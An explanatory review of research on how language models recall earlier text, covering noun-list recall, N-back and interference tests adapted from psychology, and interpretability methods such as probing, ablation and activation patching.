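To study the effect of depth, the researchers trained transformers with 1, 3, 6 and 12 layers on the Wikipedia corpus. The 1- and 3-layer models showed some recall but no sensitivity to order. With ten nouns, the 3-layer model scored 85% for both identical and reordered lists. The 6-layer model was sensitive to order, and the 12-layer model was more so, with surprisal about 5% lower for identical lists than for reordered ones. Depth may not be the cause, because the number of parameters also rose, from 30 million to 108 million.

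### Controls and a coarse internal intervention

Surprisal could drop on the second list without any memory for the nouns, because the model has by then read more text and seen one list of nouns, and either could make another list easier to predict. The new lists control for these general effects, which were small, since GPT-2 scored 96% on them. The transformer with random weights scored 100% even for identical lists, so the measure alone does not produce the effect.

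As a third control, the researchers disrupted what each position in GPT-2 attended to by randomly shuffling the rows of the learned matrices that produce the query and key vectors in all 12 layers. For ten nouns from one category, repeat surprisal was 90% in the shuffled model and 3% in the intact one. In the shuffled model, repeat surprisal was also the same for identical and reordered lists, so the model had lost all sensitivity to order.

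This intervention shows that recall depends on learned attention patterns, but not which patterns matter, because the shuffling disrupted all 144 of GPT-2's attention heads at once. It probably also made GPT-2 worse at predicting text in general, so the loss of recall may be part of a wider decline in performance. The researchers suggest ablating specific heads as a next step.

Even with a much narrower intervention, damage to copying does not by itself show that the removed part does the copying. In each of several small models, an experiment in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the one attention head that best fitted a copying pattern. In the GPT-2 family, this had little or no reliable effect on copying. Removing the same layer's MLP block, which processes each position separately, had a comparable or larger effect.

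### When recall appears in training

GPT-2 and the Wikipedia transformer were trained on very different amounts of text, which suggests that exact recall depends on training. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) tracked how exact recall develops in Pythia, a family of models with saved versions from many stages of training. They tested eight sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on lists of three nouns. They scored recall as the percentage by which surprisal fell when a noun was repeated, so 100% here means perfect recall.

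Recall appeared suddenly. It began to improve after about 1 billion training tokens, or 0.3% of the total, and levelled off at about 4 billion in the larger models and about 20 billion in the two smallest. By the end of training, the two smallest models scored about 80%, while all the larger models were close to 100%. When the second list contained new nouns, surprisal changed by less than 10%.

Recall also improved as a list went on. In the 70-million-parameter model, surprisal fell by 62% for the first noun and 95% for the third. The researchers' explanation is that each repeated noun adds evidence that the list is the same. The drop for the first noun also shows that the introduction to the list is enough to cue recall before any noun has been repeated.

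Across 27 stages of training, the largest model's recall had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with its scores on each of four standard benchmarks: predicting the last word of a passage, everyday physical reasoning and two sets of science questions. The correlations were unstable on some harder benchmarks, probably because the models never learned to do those tasks well.

Such correlations cannot show that exact recall causes the other abilities. Any two abilities that improve throughout training will have a high rank correlation, just as height and vocabulary do in a growing child. The researchers argue that recall is necessary, though not sufficient, for multiple-choice questions, where a model must retrieve one of the listed answers.

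*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the causal link by changing how a model was trained. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model without scoring its predictions of tokens that it could have copied from an earlier matching pair, which removed much of the incentive to learn copying. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. On 34 tasks that required inferring a rule from five examples and producing a new answer, however, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. These abilities can therefore develop without strong copying. The result is weaker evidence about the benchmarks in the Pythia study, which were different. Among tasks whose answers were in the prompt, the modified model also did worse on nearly all those that showed a clear difference.

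The Pythia models also showed a temporary advantage for concrete nouns, so their exact recall at first depended partly on meaning. At 1 to 2 billion training tokens, repetition reduced surprisal by 7 to 17 percentage points more for concrete nouns, such as "whisky", than for abstract ones, such as "spirituality". By the end of training, only the three smallest models still showed a difference, of 2 to 6 points. The researchers suggest that concrete nouns occur in a narrower range of contexts, where repetition may be more common, but did not test this.

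### Does the pattern show "direct indexing"?

Armeni and colleagues inferred "a form of direct indexing of the relevant words from the input buffer" because GPT-2's recall hardly changed with the length of the gap. They contrasted this with a cruder rule, such as predicting that any noun from the last 20 tokens will recur. Their results rule that out, since even the shortest gap in the GPT-2 experiments was 26 tokens. But "indexing" may suggest that the model finds a noun by its place in the list, which the scores do not establish. Oh and Linzen (2025) later described the finding in more neutral terms in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attributing it to a learned copying mechanism that draws on a non-decaying store of the input.

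A model can copy a list without using positions by matching words. After "muscle," in the second list, it can find the earlier "muscle," and predict the word that followed it. It has to match the noun as well as the comma, because the list is full of commas. A model that copies this way should show low surprisal for identical lists, high surprisal for reordered ones and no benefit for new ones. Word matching also works over any distance within the context window, so it should produce the same scores as a lookup by position.

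Transformers can learn to copy a string by matching the most recent letters to find their place in it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to copy random strings of letters, then tested it on strings in which a short sequence occurred twice, usually followed by different letters. A model that finds its place by matching should make errors when the repeated sequence is long enough to make the match ambiguous. Accuracy held steady for repeated sequences of up to four letters and fell from five onwards, which suggests that the model matched about five letters at a time. The model was trained only to copy, so the experiment does not show that GPT-2 uses the same method. Researchers had already attributed such matching to induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines the role of these heads in recalling lists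 in larger models.

A behavioural test could separate matching from positional lookup by rotating the second list so that it starts at "vapor", runs to the end of the original list and finishes with "county, muscle". Every noun would then be in a different position, but all except "vapor" and "county" would still follow the same noun as before. A model that matches words should do almost as well as on an identical list, while one that relies on position should do badly.

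Experiments on other tasks give some support to the idea that models look up items by their order. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts, such as who eats what, and measured how their internal activity changed when a question about the first fact became a question about the second. Zhou averaged this change over many lists, added the average to the model's activity on a new list of four facts, and repeated this for every other pair of positions. The model then answered with the fact at the intended position in 84% of cases for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 36% for Llama. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. All three models therefore represent the order in which facts appear and can use it to retrieve them, even when the question names a person.

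Models can also combine order with other cues. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) copied internal activity between pairs of prompts designed so that each possible mechanism would produce a different answer. With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on matching the word in the question and on a direct pointer to the answer. Without the intervention, all these mechanisms give the same correct answer, so an ordinary recall score cannot distinguish them.

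A model that represents the order of a list internally may still be unable to retrieve every item by its position. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for items at particular positions in short lists. On lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly 84% of the time when counting from the start, but only 16% of the time when counting from the end. It could count the letters in a list almost perfectly, so miscounting the list does not explain the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters in 27% of trials. Repeating a list is easier because each noun provides a cue for the next.

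Low surprisal on a repeated list also doesn't show whether the model is copying tokens or meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified some attention heads that copy individual tokens and others that copy the meanings of whole words. When they disabled either set in Llama-2-7B, the model could still copy a list of ten English words. With the token-copying heads disabled, however, it could no longer copy lists of random tokens. A model can therefore reproduce a list of ordinary nouns exactly by copying their meanings and turning these back into words. Lists of meaningless strings are a better test of whether it has kept the exact tokens.

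## Memory tests borrowed from psychology

Most memory tests for people come with instructions, whereas the stories about Mary's lists included no instruction to remember anything. Researchers have rewritten many of the human tests as prompts and scored the models' answers. This lets them test commercial models whose probabilities are not available, and compare the results with human data. But a model can also fail by misinterpreting the instructions, even when the right information is in its context.

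### Turning a laboratory task into a prompt

Psychology tests rewritten as prompts usually keep the original items and rules but drop the timing. In a digit-span test, people see a series of digits and repeat it after the digits have disappeared. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this and 12 other tests for 54 open-weight models, but left the digits in the context. Models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When repeating three digits backwards, models scored 61% and people 96%. Because the digits were still available to the models, neither result shows how many digits a model can store.

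Experimenters can score a model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Suppose the right answer is "match", and a model gives it a probability of 0.45, against 0.55 for "no match" (invented figures). If the model always picks the likelier option, it gets this item wrong, just as it would if "match" had a probability of 0.01, and only the probabilities distinguish the two cases.

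*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) tested models' knowledge of language both by asking them for judgements and by measuring probabilities directly. The direct measurements generally gave results that were as good or better, so a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) similarly reports that small models can fail a test because of its extra demands.

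Hou and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. They calculated how often a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% would mean confidence was uninformative. In the 41 models that allowed a good comparison, the figure was 76% when confidence was measured by the probabilities of the answers and 57% when the models stated their confidence.

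### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Here is a short 2-back sequence, with the answers to the 1-back version for comparison:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | k | t | k | m | m | t | m |
| Letter two back | – | – | k | t | k | m | m |
| 2-back answer | no | no | match | no | no | no | match |
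| 1-back answer | no | no | no | no | match | no | no |

The "m" at position 5 is a lure, because it repeats a recent letter at the wrong distance. People must remember the last N letters in order and update them at every step. Their performance typically drops sharply at 3-back.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, were the first to give this task to a language model. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 50 sequences of 24 letters for each N from 1 to 3. Each sequence had 8 matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on a measure of sensitivity:

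d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it wrongly calls matches. To calculate d′, the function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and the false-alarm value is subtracted from the hit value. With 69% hits and 31% false alarms, d′ is about 1, which the researchers took as the sign that a model had reached its limit.

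GPT-3.5's d′ fell as N rose and was close to 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues concluded that it had a working memory capacity of about three, much like a person's. GPT-4's d′ was still well above the threshold at 3-back, and the researchers did not test it further because of the cost.

Some of their other results fit poorly with a limit on storage, since a model that can store three letters should have no trouble at 1-back, where it compares each letter with the one just before it. Six open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, from the Bloomz, ChatGLM and Vicuna families, did not reliably exceed the threshold even at 1-back. GPT-3.5's d′ at 1-back also fell to about 1 when the researchers surrounded each letter with random symbols.

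The instructions may have contributed. They told the model to respond when a letter was "the same as the previous two letter(s) ago", which is hard to parse. But GPT-3.5's performance also declined in a version with clearer wording and step-by-step reasoning, so wording cannot be the whole explanation.

### Which task is the model doing?

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) reused the same letter sequences but made the models name the letters they were comparing, as in "k and t are different". Before each test, the models saw a 24-letter example with the correct answers. The table shows how often each model named the right earlier letter.

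| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the immediately preceding letter almost every time, whatever N was, as if it were doing the 1-back task. To test this further, Hu and Lewis gave models the 2-back instructions, supplied answers that fitted the 1-back, 2-back or 3-back task, and measured the average log probability of the letters named in each set. Qwen 1.5 14B gave the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after the worked example. Gemma 2 27B favoured the 2-back answers only after the worked example, while Llama 3.1 70B did so from the instructions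 alone.

Gemma 2 27B started each 2-back sequence correctly but drifted towards 1-back answers about halfway through. When the researchers filled its earlier replies with 1-back errors, it became more likely to make further 1-back errors, so its own mistakes had apparently served as misleading examples. Its 57% average therefore reflects accurate early answers and poor later ones, rather than a memory that holds two letters about half the time.

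Llama 3.1 70B kept to the assigned task much longer. At 10-back, it named the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% when it was first shown worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back. Random guessing among the 20 letters used would be right about 5% of the time.

Weak models improved greatly when they had to write out the last two or three letters before answering, so they could access the letters. But this format both makes the task explicit and places the target letter just before the answer, so it is unclear which of these the models needed.

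Competition between neighbouring letters could also produce answers from the wrong position. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen 1.5 14B, which failed to get two consecutive four-letter practice sequences right in ten attempts, despite corrections. For models that do attempt the right task, Gong's internal tests in 2026 favour competition.

A low N-back score can thus mean that the model misunderstood the task or stopped following it. Checking comprehension can itself change the score. When Hu and Lewis replaced the worked example with interactive practice, Llama 3.1 70B's 3-back accuracy fell from 93% to 62%.

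More recent tests also found errors that a limited store would not explain. At 2-back, the 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested without practice reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The excess of false alarms was no smaller among the larger models, which had 27 to 141 billion parameters. The 54 models responded to true matches only 5 percentage points more often than to lures, while the human difference was 37 points. Only three models had a larger difference than people, and all three reasoned before answering. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) reports that vision-language models were often near chance on 2-back and 3-back tests with positions in a grid.

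### Finding the latest value

In an interference test, a model must recall one of several values that the same item has had. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a patient's blood pressure, which is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The earlier readings can disrupt recall of the latest one (proactive interference), and the later readings can disrupt recall of the first (retroactive interference).

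Wang and Sun tested proactive interference with 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, in a stream that mixed all the categories, and the model then had to give the latest value of each. The models included members of the Qwen3, Llama 4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2 and Grok 3 families, as well as DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of values:

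accuracy ≈ a − b · log₂(number of values)

Each doubling of the number of values therefore lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, b. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. The shape of the decline depended on the order of the stream. When all the values for one category appeared consecutively, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped to nearly zero.

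Misunderstanding the task is a less likely explanation for the errors here than in the N-back task. Models could correctly state that the answers were at the end of the stream, but stating this did not improve their accuracy. An instruction to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 values per category, and errors clustered around where the instruction appeared. A fake exchange, in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier values, helped much more. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values as it had at 30 to 45 without it.

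To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46. Neither length alone nor the number of old values competing with each answer can explain that drop, because both stayed the same while the number of answers the model had to give increased.

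Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, used a better control. They asked for the value of one variable and compared prompts of equal length with and without earlier values for it. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect without earlier values and got worse as more were added. Of its 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of the variable asked about.

The same study shows that newer models can overcome this kind of interference. With 256 old values, GPT-4o found the current one in only 3 or 4 of 36 prompts, depending on the answer format. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 34, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 36. The three successful models reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4o still did poorly when it wrote a single sentence of reasoning. These prompts asked for one value at a time, so they do not show how the newer models would do when asked for 46 at once.

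Guo and colleagues also gave newer models a harder test, with logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 and ran out of room for its answer in 9 others. Both models answered correctly in all 40 cases when the prompt listed the final contents.

These failures are weak evidence of interference, because the model has to follow a long chain of moves to work out the answer and could make a mistake at any step. In one case, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then got one wrong. All 13 of its completed wrong answers named an earlier occupant of the slot, but almost any wrong answer would do so after so many moves among 16 slots.

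### Do two patterns mean two mechanisms?

Chattaraj and Raj tested 39 models for both kinds of interference, using the same streams. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's o-series. Average accuracy on the first value was 94% with 3 values per category, 96% with 50, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3% over the same range.

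They argue that two distinct mechanisms are responsible. In their account, finding the first value depends on how well the model's representation of it survives later updates, while finding the latest depends on attention selecting it over competing values. They scored each model on each question by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. The two scores correlated at only 0.21. Model size explained about half of the variation in the first-value score but only 6% in the latest-value score. When models failed to give the first value, they gave no value 51% of the time and another value from the right category 46% of the time. For the latest value, the figures were 43% and 56%.

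Psychologists call this kind of pattern a dissociation: some factor affects performance on one task but not on another. It is good evidence against the idea that a single quantity, such as memory capacity, determines both scores. It is much weaker evidence for two mechanisms, because one mechanism can respond differently to two questions. Suppose that attention always chooses among the N values of a category in the same way, and that the right value scores m higher than each of the others:

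accuracy = eᵐ / (eᵐ + N − 1)

If the question about the first value produces a margin of 5 and the question about the latest a margin of 3 (invented figures), the results are:

| Values per category | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 91% |
| 50 | 75% | 29% |
| 300 | 33% | 6% |

This simple model reproduces the large gap with one mechanism. If larger networks had a bigger margin for the first value only, the model would also reproduce the difference in the effect of size.

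Wang and Sun drew the opposite conclusion. They proposed a single limited resource because accuracy fell in a similar way with more values, more categories and longer values. But similar curves can have different causes. When each value was a string of ten words, accuracy dropped below 40% in every model. Copying errors alone could cause a drop that large, because a model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get the whole string right only 35% of the time.

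The correlation of 0.21 is also hard to interpret. With 39 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so the true correlation could be moderate. On the logarithmic scale, almost 60% of the first-value score comes from streams with 50 or fewer values per category, where average accuracy was close to its ceiling and models had little room to differ. The latest-value score was unstable, since accuracy with 200 or more values varied between sessions from above 85% to below 5%. Both problems tend to weaken a correlation.

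Some results suggest problems with how the models answered rather than with their memory. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0% on the first value with 3 values per category and 76% with 300, the reverse of forgetting. The reasoning models o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0 out of 188 on the latest value. A model would get that score if it were perfect with 3 values and always wrong with 10 or more. This sudden drop could come from reasoning that hit an output limit, a problem that prevented Wang and Sun from testing reasoning models beyond about 100 values. The estimates of model size are also doubtful, because they give GPT-4.1 and its much smaller "nano" version the same 1.76 trillion parameters.

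Another possible cause is that the layout of the stream made the first values easier to find. Every category's first value was in an opening block of 46 pairs, while the latest values were scattered among the later updates. A fairer comparison would put the latest values in a closing block.

Errors also vary with the test and the answer format. Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers about the latest value tended to come from early in short streams, whereas Guo and colleagues found that models favoured the most recent of the old values. On a test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate on open and multiple-choice questions, but old preferences made up 82% of its errors on the open questions and 29% on the multiple-choice ones.

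Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that their data cannot rule out a single mechanism with two bottlenecks. They recorded only the models' answers, and many of the models were commercial systems whose internal activity outside researchers cannot observe. For the open models, they suggest disabling individual attention heads. If disabling some heads impaired recall of the first value but not the latest, and disabling others did the reverse, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

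## How researchers locate the parts responsible

Researchers disable part of a network (ablation), as Chattaraj and Raj suggest doing with attention heads. Researchers also train probes to read information from a network's activity, and copy activity from one run of a model into another (activation patching).

All three methods depend on how a transformer passes information along. At each position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP block reads from this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to give each possible next token a score, called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, the formula that also turns attention scores into weights. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of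 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

Suppose Mary's list is "county, muscle, vapor" in one story and "county, onion, vapor" in another. When she starts reading the list again with "county", a model with verbatim memory should predict "muscle" in the first story and "onion" in the second. The experimenter wants to find the parts of the network that cause this difference.

### Training a probe

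A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the network's activity. The steps are:

1. Run the model on many stories that contain one list or the other, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and position.
2. Label each recording "muscle" or "onion".
3. Train a classifier on some of the recordings. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the recording by a learned weight, adds up the results and chooses a noun according to the total.
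4. Measure its accuracy on recordings from other stories.

High accuracy shows that the activity encodes the noun's identity in a form that a linear classifier can extract. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the network may still encode the noun in another form.

A powerful probing classifier can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an LSTM-based language model. They built a control task in which every word had a random but fixed label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

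| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but 5.4 points more selective on the second. It may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because individual words are easier to recognise there.

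A control task is useful only if it captures the shortcut the probe might take. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, whereas the word's control label never changes, so the control may be too unlike real language. As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly it allows the labels to be encoded.

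Position is another likely shortcut in memory experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states will restore an answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

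### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the model's activity. They trained a linear classifier to detect the property, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than guessing the most common label. The model then had to predict words from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

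Researchers erased information from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, just before its final prediction step. Its accuracy at predicting words was 94% before they erased anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
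| Start of a phrase | 85% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probe detected the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicted words just as well after this information was erased. The erasure affected only the last step, so an earlier layer might already have used the information.

The result also depended on the test, which was easy because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. BERT thus seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to infer a word from context.

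Erasure can also remove too much. To erase grammatical relations between words, the method had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12%, so little of the drop can be attributed to losing grammatical relations.

### Ablating a component

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component:

1. Measure the model's performance on a set of inputs.
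2. Run the same inputs again, but replace the component's output and let the rest of the network respond normally.
3. Measure the change in performance.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen components of the same kind.

Researchers have three main ways to replace a component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different input.

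Suppose one number in a head's output is 10.5 when the noun is "muscle" and 9.5 when it is "onion". Mean ablation sets it to the average, 10, which removes the information about the noun. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which later layers may depend on for reasons unrelated to memory. Resampling inserts 9.5 or 10.5, which are both normal values, but the effect depends on which one it inserts, so experimenters average over many replacements.

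If replacing a component lowers performance much more than replacing random components does, the component is necessary for those inputs, with that replacement and the rest of the network intact. This doesn't show that the component carries the noun, because a head that only detects that Mary is rereading a list could be just as necessary.

A component whose removal impairs recall may be necessary for almost everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Ablating the components that recurred across examples of a task reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. But circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. To show that a component is specific to recall, an experimenter also needs to test abilities that its removal should not affect.

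### Patching between two inputs

Activation patching compares inputs that differ in one respect, such as the second noun in Mary's list:

1. Run the model on the "muscle" story and save its internal activity. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the "onion" story. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the "onion" story again, but replace one component's output with the saved output from the "muscle" story.
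4. Measure how far the prediction moves from "onion" towards "muscle".
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the logit difference, here LD = logit("muscle") − logit("onion"), and converting it to a fraction:

fraction recovered = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

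If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run (invented figures), the fraction is

(−1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 3/8 = 37.5%

The model still prefers "onion", but only by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 55. Counting changed answers would miss this partial effect. In Gong's 2-back test, the most important head recovered between 16% and 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

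A large fraction means that the component carries a difference between the two inputs that affects the answer. Patching cannot find components that do the same thing in both runs, such as a head that detects that Mary is rereading a list. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that make the model answer with a country.

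Copying a component's clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. A sufficient component may still depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit in which an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair by predicting "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer because that output already reflects the information the head copied.

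### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose that heads A and B both copy "muscle" from the first list, and the model recalls the word as long as one of them works. In another model, A and B work side by side, and each supplies only part of the information that a later layer needs to identify "muscle", so recall needs both. In both cases, the corrupted run uses a story without the first list, so neither head has anything to copy. Heimersheim and Nanda use logical OR and AND to analyse such cases:

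| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head | Recall survives | Recall fails |
| Ablate both heads | Recall fails | Recall fails |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | Recall returns | Recall still fails |
| Restore both heads in the corrupted run | Recall returns | Recall returns |

In the first model, an experimenter who ablated one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B mattered. Ablating heads in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three. Restoring heads one at a time identifies both A and B with much less computation.

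Ablation and patching can also give different results without this kind of redundancy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching any one of several components can change an answer even when ablating any one of them does not. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the logit difference in favour of "muscle", for a total of 2. Removing one leaves 1, so the model still answers "muscle". If each head would contribute −1.5 in the "onion" story, patching in one head's output from that story gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer changes. Patching has the larger effect because it adds support for "onion" as well as removing support for "muscle".

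Later layers often compensate for an ablated component. Because outputs add up in the residual stream, researchers can calculate how much a component contributes directly to a token's logit and compare this with how far the logit falls after ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they resampled the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, reduced it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the change in the model's output reflected only about 30% of what the layer normally contributes.

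Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

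Part of this repair, possibly 30%, came from normalization rather than from another component taking over. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the correct token's logit was 15 and the head contributed 0.5, scaling up the rest by 2% gives 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

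Some of the repair after an ablation comes from particular heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a task in which the model must complete a sentence with a name that appeared earlier. After the researchers ablated the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads attended to it more and copied it instead. Heads that normally suppress the name attended to it less, and two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair. If ablating a component has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component plays a small part in the intact model.

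### Interventions that create abnormal activity

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no text would produce. In the example with 9.5 and 10.5, the head never outputs 10, even though that is the mean. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that both zero and mean ablation take a model too far from its possible activity, which is one reason to use resampling.

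Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting a prompt by replacing a name with a similar one and by adding random noise to the name's representation. When they looked for MLP layers involved in recalling facts, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. In a name-copying task, noise made one attention head seem to harm performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps by detecting a repeated name. Noise had largely removed the head's normal attention pattern, so the experiment no longer measured what the head usually does.

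Patching with activity from real text reduces but does not remove this problem, because a patch can combine features that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds abnormal activity after many kinds of intervention and shows that it can be harmless or misleading. In a misleading case, the patch may produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common such cases are, and tests methods for detecting them on examples where the correct verdict is known.

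### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if each intervention works as intended, several circuits may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 possible interpretations as a sequence of logical operations.

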